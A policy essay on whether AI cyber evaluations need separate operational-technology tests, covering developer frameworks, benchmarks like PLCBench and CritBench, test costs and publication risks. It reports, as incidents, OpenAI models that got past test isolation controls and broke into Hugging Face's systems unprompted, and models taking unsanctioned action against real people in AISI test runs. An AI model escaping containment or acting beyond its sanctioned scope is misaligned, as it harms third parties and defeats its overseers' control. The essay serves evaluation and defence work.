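METR's template includes a sample threshold at which, it warns, a model could enable significant damage to critical infrastructure. A model meets the threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 would probably have met it, judging by their results on AISI's longest tasks, but the test doesn't measure whether either model could damage physical equipment such as a turbine.

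METR says that the code does not prescribe this threshold and that the template is only an example. The template also requires a developer to look for additional risks from its model's particular abilities. A developer could use this provision to assess OT attacks as a separate risk, without waiting for regulators to change the code.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, which sorts models into tiers for cyber offence and several other risks. The company's scaling policy does not include the cyber tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the EU and Californian requirements, also has tiers for cyber offence.

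According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI's framework defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition applies whatever the method of attack.

The definition would exclude most industrial attacks on record, which disrupted services for hours or days, because a temporary loss of heat or water usually destroys little property. An explosion, a toxic release or the destruction of many machines would be more likely to qualify. General cyber tests do not measure whether a model could help cause such damage, so a company that seriously applied the definition to industrial attacks would need another kind of test.

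### System cards and misuse filters

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's headline cyber results mostly concern flaws in ordinary software. The summary of its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 highlights four tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym. Mythos 5.1 did much better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5 on almost all the card's cyber tests.

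The summary in the Opus 5 card lists both company and outside tests: the same four tests, a fifth called CyScenarioBench, and cyber range tests by AISI. AISI has both corporate and industrial ranges, and the summary does not specify which AISI used. Anthropic distinguishes between stages of an attack, reporting that Opus 5 had become better at finding flaws but remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. It could also report the results of an industrial test by stage.

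In the card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic discusses cyber abilities separately from the evaluations under its scaling policy, as the outline in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) shows. This fits the policy, which has no cyber threshold at which Anthropic must add safeguards. A strong cyber result can still lead Anthropic to add them.

Anthropic's rules on misuse name physical sabotage, a harm that its scaling policy leaves out. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company's filters for Claude Fable 5 are meant to block "cyber-physical sabotage", along with ransomware, data theft and other prohibited uses.

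A ban does not show how well the filters recognise such requests. Plant engineers routinely change set points and reload controller programs, and an intruder may attack a plant by doing the same things. Industrial requests may therefore be harder to classify than requests for ransomware, and a developer could find out only by including them in its safeguard tests.

The distinction between ability and safeguards is especially important for Anthropic's models because of how they are released. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, but organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. An OT test on Mythos would give a better idea of what the model can do, and the same test on Fable would show how much of that ability the public can use.

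### Government testing

AISI has an industrial range and has published separate results from it, which is more than the developers' frameworks require. But it is not a regulator, so while developers can consider its results when deciding on safeguards, no score on the range automatically triggers them.

The United States has much of what it would need for similar tests, but it is spread across different institutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models, is part of NIST, which also publishes the government's guide to OT security. The Department of Energy's laboratories have industrial test sites and people who know how to run them. PNNL's water plant experiment with Anthropic shows that a developer and a laboratory can work together, but its purpose was to help defenders, and it was not a required test before a model's release.

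In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions that can test models before release. Such an institution could test models from several companies in one industrial laboratory, which would make the models' scores easier to compare.

The same document describes an incident relevant to planning such a laboratory. During internal cyber tests with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it. A model that escaped from an industrial test in the same way might reach working equipment, so software barriers alone would be poor protection.

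### What the OT security industry wants

The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group that works on the security of industrial systems, has concentrated on defending plants. On 17 November 2026 it published *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, based on four roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure sectors, government and cybersecurity. The report makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the US administration in three areas: better basic security, AI-based defences for OT, and greater resilience during disruptions. Testing AI models is not one of these areas. The report's main demand is that operational resilience become a central objective of US policy on AI security.

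The OT Cyber Coalition emphasizes resilience even though it considers AI-enabled attacks on OT "no longer hypothetical" and warns that attackers already use AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers. Past incidents support this emphasis, since manual operation and backups limited the harm in Ukraine and Poland. Both measures would work equally well whether or not the attacker used AI.

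Companies that sell industrial security products would benefit from more spending on defence, and this may have influenced the recommendations. The coalition was also addressing lawmakers and officials, who can fund utilities and set their security requirements, rather than the companies that train AI models. Its silence on model tests is therefore weak evidence that industrial operators consider them unnecessary.

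## The arguments for and against a separate domain

Many of the arguments for treating OT separately were made about subjects other than AI evaluation. Lee (2025), the chief executive of Dragos, was writing about defending plants when he told company leaders that they must distinguish IT security from OT security and that OT needs its own protective measures. Several of the objections also come from debates about defence, such as how much effort should go into taking controllers off the internet. An argument can therefore be right about defending plants without justifying separate tasks, scores or capability thresholds.

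### Whether IT skill carries over

The most direct argument for separate tests is that attacks on plants need skills that IT tests do not measure. Zhou and colleagues hold this view, arguing that exploiting software or getting a controller to accept a change is only an intermediate outcome in an industrial system. Their simulated plants show one of the further skills an attack can need. The protective logic mostly reacted to extreme values of a single variable, such as a very high water level. Less extreme values could still be harmful in combination, but a model had to manage two variables at once to produce them. A test that ends when the model captures a flag or gains an administrator's account cannot measure that ability.

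CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, gives a more general reason. It argues that a test of dangerous capabilities should ask how a model's performance changes a credible path to harm, not only whether the model can do the task. It compares the path to a ladder, with some rungs already in the attacker's possession and others supplied by AI. A general cyber test measures the IT skills that a plant engineer with a grudge mainly lacks, but it reveals little about whether a model could supply the industrial knowledge that a hacker who has never seen a PLC would need.

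However, general ability may carry over to OT, in which case a good IT test would predict the OT result at much lower cost. The best evidence that it carries over also comes from PLCBench, where GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, succeeded at least once with every combination of controller and process. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer have to learn everything they need about the target in advance, because a capable model can work out some of it during the attack. CAI, the agent that finished sixth in the Dragos contest, is also a general hacking agent, although Alias Robotics' *Dragos OT CTF 2025* acknowledges that it has practical limits in operations lasting several days.

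Samuel Linares, who leads OT security at the consulting firm Accenture, says in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) that the new models could guide "even someone that doesn't know anything about OT" into doing very dangerous things. No published OT trial has measured this kind of uplift for complete novices.

The results for the other four models in PLCBench suggest that evaluators should not rely on general skills carrying over to OT. On the two controllers that every model could operate, these capable general models achieved the objective in 15 of 24 attempts on the single tank but in only 3 of 24 on the harder process, with four linked tanks. Without an OT test, nobody would know how well GPT-5.5's skills carried over either.

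Testers could settle much of this dispute with data. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index. If testers also gave a few dozen models an OT test, they could check how closely the index predicts the OT score. Most new models would not need the OT test if the index predicted the score closely, but the index would be a poor substitute if models with similar index values had very different OT scores.

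### When the office network is the obstacle

A model's skill with controllers matters less if it can't reach one. The first models AISI tested on Cooling Tower got stuck in the IT part, and most attackers in past incidents spent far longer getting in than working on the equipment. IT tests might therefore give enough warning, since a model that fails them cannot attack a plant through the office network on its own.

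Arithmetic shows when this objection holds. Let p₁ be the chance that a model reaches the control network, p₂ the chance that it can then operate the controller, and p₃ the chance that it can then cause a lasting physical effect. The chance that the whole attack succeeds is p₁ × p₂ × p₃. If p₁ is 0.3, that chance cannot exceed 0.3, even if the model always succeeds at the other two steps. The table compares two hypothetical models. Model A is better with industrial equipment (p₂ = 0.9, p₃ = 0.8) than model B (p₂ = 0.5, p₃ = 0.2).

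| Chance of reaching the control network | Highest possible result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| 1 (the attacker already has access) | 1 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

In the first row, a safety team that knew only the IT score could still conclude that at least seven attacks in ten would fail. In the third row, the team could rule out almost no result from the IT score, and the two models' results differ by nearly 60 percentage points. Better IT skills could hardly improve model B's overall result, while doubling its success rate at the last stage would double that result.

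The numbers are illustrative, and real scores from different tests cannot be multiplied in this way. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy range in every completed run, and GPT-5.5 achieved 38 of 48 objectives in PLCBench. Multiplying the two rates gives 79 per cent, but that figure does not describe either model or any existing plant. The tests used different networks, budgets and starting points. The stages of a real attack also affect one another. For example, an intruder who sets off alarms in the office network may find that operators have already switched the plant to manual control.

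The objection was sound when even the best models struggled with simple office networks, and it still holds for weaker models. It never applied to exposed devices, or to an attacker who gets in before asking a model for help. Both cases belong in the last row of the table, where the IT score sets no limit.

### Saturated IT tests

IT tests are also becoming less able to distinguish between the best models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to stay challenging for years are "saturated in months". According to Epoch AI, some observers this spring saw little difference between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, partly because both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks used to compare them.

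Newer tests then revealed a large gap. One of them, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in exploiting 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Epoch AI still counted it among the unsaturated benchmarks in June, but in September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100 per cent on it.

Testers can respond by writing harder IT tests, and some already have. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the consultancy noze, the same model scored only 39 per cent on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers, also got mixed results. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on its short tasks in network attack and in finding and exploiting flaws, but 52 per cent on evasion, one point more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Evasion matters a great deal to attackers who want to spend months inside a plant's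 network, as the Triton attackers did, so an IT test can still measure improvement in at least one skill useful for industrial attacks.

OT tests become saturated too. With ready-made tools, GPT-5.1 solved 98 per cent of CritBench's live tasks when the benchmark first appeared. Saturation alone is therefore a weak reason for OT tests, because it only shows that testers need something harder. It is a better reason when combined with the arithmetic above. Once the leading models nearly always get through the office network, the remaining differences in what they could do to a plant come from the later stages, which a harder browser test would not measure.

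### Physical harm and early warning

An owner can restore a deleted database from a backup but has to replace a broken compressor, and people may go without heat or water in the meantime. Protecting a plant is also slow. Nozomi Networks' *How CISOs Should Rethink OT/IoT Cybersecurity Priorities*, from a company that sells industrial security products, argues that generic IT security playbooks are not enough for OT and that the central issue is time. The experts Alspach interviewed add that interrupting a physical process to fix a weakness has its own consequences. Plants therefore need earlier warning than offices do.

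An owner who can replace a vulnerable device only during a yearly shutdown may have to wait up to 12 months. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the previous trend in cyber ability, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. An owner who had relied on that trend would have had about 7 months less to prepare than expected. Regular OT tests that score partial progress might reveal a jump in industrial skills sooner than incident reports would.

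It is less clear that the warning would change what the owner does. A utility that learned that models had become better at manipulating pumps would take its controllers off the internet, separate its networks, keep backups and practise manual operation. It should do all of this anyway if it learns that models can break into hardened office networks. For most plant owners, an OT score would make these measures more urgent but would not change them.

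Developers, by contrast, can tighten a model's safeguards much faster than a utility can replace its equipment. If an OT test showed that a model was unusually good at industrial attacks, its developer could delay the release or limit who gets access. Equipment makers could also learn from such tests. Zhou and colleagues recommend protective logic that covers dangerous combinations of values as well as extreme ones. Where the consequences warrant it, they also recommend safety mechanisms that do not depend on values an intruder can change through the ordinary controller. But manufacturers could learn this from a few good studies, without a test of every new model.

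The severity of physical harm is a reason to pay attention to OT, but it does not by itself justify treating OT as a separate domain. Colonial Pipeline's customers ran out of fuel after an attack on business computers, and most interference with controllers has not damaged equipment. A developer worried about deaths or destroyed machinery could define its threshold by those outcomes, whatever equipment the attacker uses. It would still need OT tests as evidence of whether a model meets that threshold, but it would not need a separate threshold for OT.

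### Exposed equipment

Some of the most disruptive recent attacks required so little skill that a model's ability may hardly matter. Doc McConnell, a former CISA branch chief who now works for the device security company Finite State, told Alspach that much of what defenders have seen in OT "does not require anything particularly novel". *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues more broadly that risk also depends on whether attackers adopt a model and how much harm they could do with it. In its case study, models mostly complied with requests for help with cyberattacks, but the paper rated the risk moderate because the help gave attackers limited advantages.

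On this view, the effort would be better spent removing thousands of exposed controllers. Much of that work remains undone, even in government. Starks (2026), in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT*, reports that US auditors found federal agencies had not taken required security steps for OT. A coalition is urging CISA to issue a binding directive.

Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, however, expects AI to change which plants are worth attacking. Some industrial systems exist in only a dozen copies. An attack tool for one is useless almost everywhere else, which used to make writing it a poor investment. Now, he told Alspach, it takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". Harry Thomas of Frenos agrees that operators can no longer rely on the obscurity of their equipment. If they are right, an exposure count would miss plants that have been safe mainly because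 nobody had studied them.

The three-dollar figure seems rhetorical. In Forescout's experiment, adapting an exploit to a similar controller took more than eight hours and cost over $500 in the final session alone, and an expert had to guide the model. Newer models would probably do better, but neither man cited a measurement, and GuidePoint and Frenos both sell security services. Alspach offers the Monterrey intrusion as a real example, although that attacker never got past a login page.

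Removing exposed devices and testing models are mostly jobs for different organisations, so a developer's OT test does not take money from a water utility. But developers and utilities compete for the few people who understand both hacking and industrial processes.

The exposure argument is more useful as advice on what to test. McConnell expects AI mainly to increase the volume and pace of ordinary attacks. A test of that effect would measure how many poorly protected simulated sites one person could attack in a day, with and without a model's help. CritBench and PLCBench instead measure whether a model can handle one device at a time.

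### One plant and the next

The rare systems Wieczorek describes are also a problem for testers, because a result from one plant may predict little about another. In PLCBench, the models failed all three attempts in 42 of the 80 combinations of model, controller and process, and succeeded in all three in 12. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts on the Siemens and Schneider controllers (96 per cent) and in 15 of 24 on the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi ones (63 per cent). If a developer had set a limit of 80 per cent, the model would have exceeded it on the first pair of controllers but not on the second.

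Zhou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 79 per cent for GPT-5.5, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 67 to 92 per cent. They calculated the interval by resampling the 16 combinations of controller and process, so it indicates how much the result depends on those particular combinations. It does not cover refineries or power plants, which were not in the sample. Evaluators would need to test more kinds of plant to fill this gap, rather than run more attempts on the same tank.

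The U.S. Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes Stormbreaker, a new testbed designed to let users vary the site. The department developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to test models in power systems and OT. Users can change one component at a time, such as the tools, the instructions or the target environment, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. This second method measures the limit of a model's ability instead of a pass rate, so it would take longer to become saturated. The announcement contains no test results, and it is not yet known whether a limit found on one simulated grid holds for another.

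Office networks also differ, and nobody rejects IT ranges for that reason, but they have much more in common than industrial plants do. A Windows server works the same way in a bank and a bakery, while a boiler and a water tower have different physics. This variety is a strong argument against using a single OT score to cover all plants. It is a much weaker argument against running OT tasks, because evaluators can only find out how much the results depend on the plant by running several different tasks.

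### Cost, isolation and publication

A realistic OT test needs controllers, a simulated process, and engineers who can keep both running. Few AI developers have these, but some government laboratories do. The water plant that PNNL (2026) used with Claude is part of the Control Environment Laboratory Resource, which PNNL manages for CISA. NLR, a US energy laboratory, offers an isolated cyber range, connected to real devices, for attacks on AI models. Developers could share these facilities. They could also try each new model on a software PLC first and book laboratory time only for models that do well.

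These laboratories would need strict isolation. Zhou and colleagues used their own controllers on a network with no route to the internet or to working equipment, and simulated the physical process so nothing could break. AISI's *Incident Report* gives a strong reason for these precautions. In July 2026, models with open internet access took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs.

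Publication is a harder problem than cost. Open tests let outsiders check results and notice new abilities early. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from Fudan University, argues that a shortage of open, reproducible cyber ranges makes early detection difficult. It provides eight ranges with 156 internal machines, plus 110 flaws in real web applications, but all of them represent web or enterprise systems. An industrial equivalent would let universities check results like Booz Allen's, which Townsend and Daws reported without enough detail for anyone to repeat the test.

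Attackers may also learn from an openly published test. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that PLCBench's prompts, tools and process models could reduce the work needed to assemble an attack. They plan to release the framework, process models, scoring rules, cleaned-up prompts and results. They will withhold credentials, working attack scripts, the exact commands that succeeded and complete records of successful attempts on real controllers. Keppler and colleagues describe CritBench as open source.

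Some dangers remain even if evaluators withhold the successful commands. Someone with an openly available model could use an automatically scored test to train it to get better at the tasks. Helper tools like CritBench's are also useful outside the test. Even a table of results could help attackers choose a model. Frenos avoided this problem by not naming the models in its study of attack plans.

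Much of the software for industrial protocols is already public, so publishing a simple benchmark probably adds little risk. The risk grows as the tasks become more like work on a real plant. Testers could publish their methods, the scores for each stage and a few easy tasks, and keep the realistic scenarios private, which would also keep them out of models' training data. But outsiders would then have to trust the testers. Some relevant evidence may already be private, since Dragos' *Frontier AI in OT Defense* (2026) mentions that Lee has done "non-public work with frontier AI labs".

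### Tasks, scores and thresholds

The case for separate tasks is strong. The industrial skills are at least partly distinct, the first stage no longer holds back the best models, and even someone who expects general ability to carry over needs OT results to confirm it. The objections about cost and variety are reasons to choose the tasks carefully and share the facilities. The Frontier Model Forum already advises developers to set out attacks step by step and to update their threat models regularly. A developer that did this for a waterworks would soon find steps that its existing tests leave out.

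Reporting separate scores takes little extra work once the tasks exist, and results can go unused if they are published without enough detail. Epoch AI's index includes results from AISI's ranges only as the average number of steps completed. For the newer Mythos Preview, AISI had published only the number of completed attempts on Cooling Tower, so Epoch AI could not count the first known success on that range in the model's index value. However, a single OT score would be misleading because plants vary. Scores for each site and each stage would be more informative, and testers could share the most sensitive ones only with governments and developers.

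A separate threshold is much harder to justify at present. OpenAI's Critical threshold already refers to "hardened real-world critical systems", and a model that reaches it needs the company's strongest safeguards with or without specialist knowledge of industrial systems. If those safeguards failed to recognise industrial requests, the company should test its filters on such requests, which doesn't require a new threshold.

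An OT threshold would make the most difference for a model that was unremarkable at general hacking but very good with industrial equipment. Nobody has publicly identified such a model. GPT-5.5 did far better on PLCBench than on Cooling Tower, but it was also one of the best models at IT attacks at the time. Developers would also have to choose a level for the threshold without a human baseline. If it covered only help with planned physical damage, it would miss the simple attacks that have caused much of the recent disruption. Lowering it to include them might make it apply to any model that can explain a controller's manual.

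For now, a developer could count OT results as evidence towards its general cyber threshold. The case for a separate OT threshold would be stronger if a model with mediocre IT scores succeeded at several kinds of plant, or if a controlled trial showed that a model enabled novices to cause physical effects they could not cause without it.
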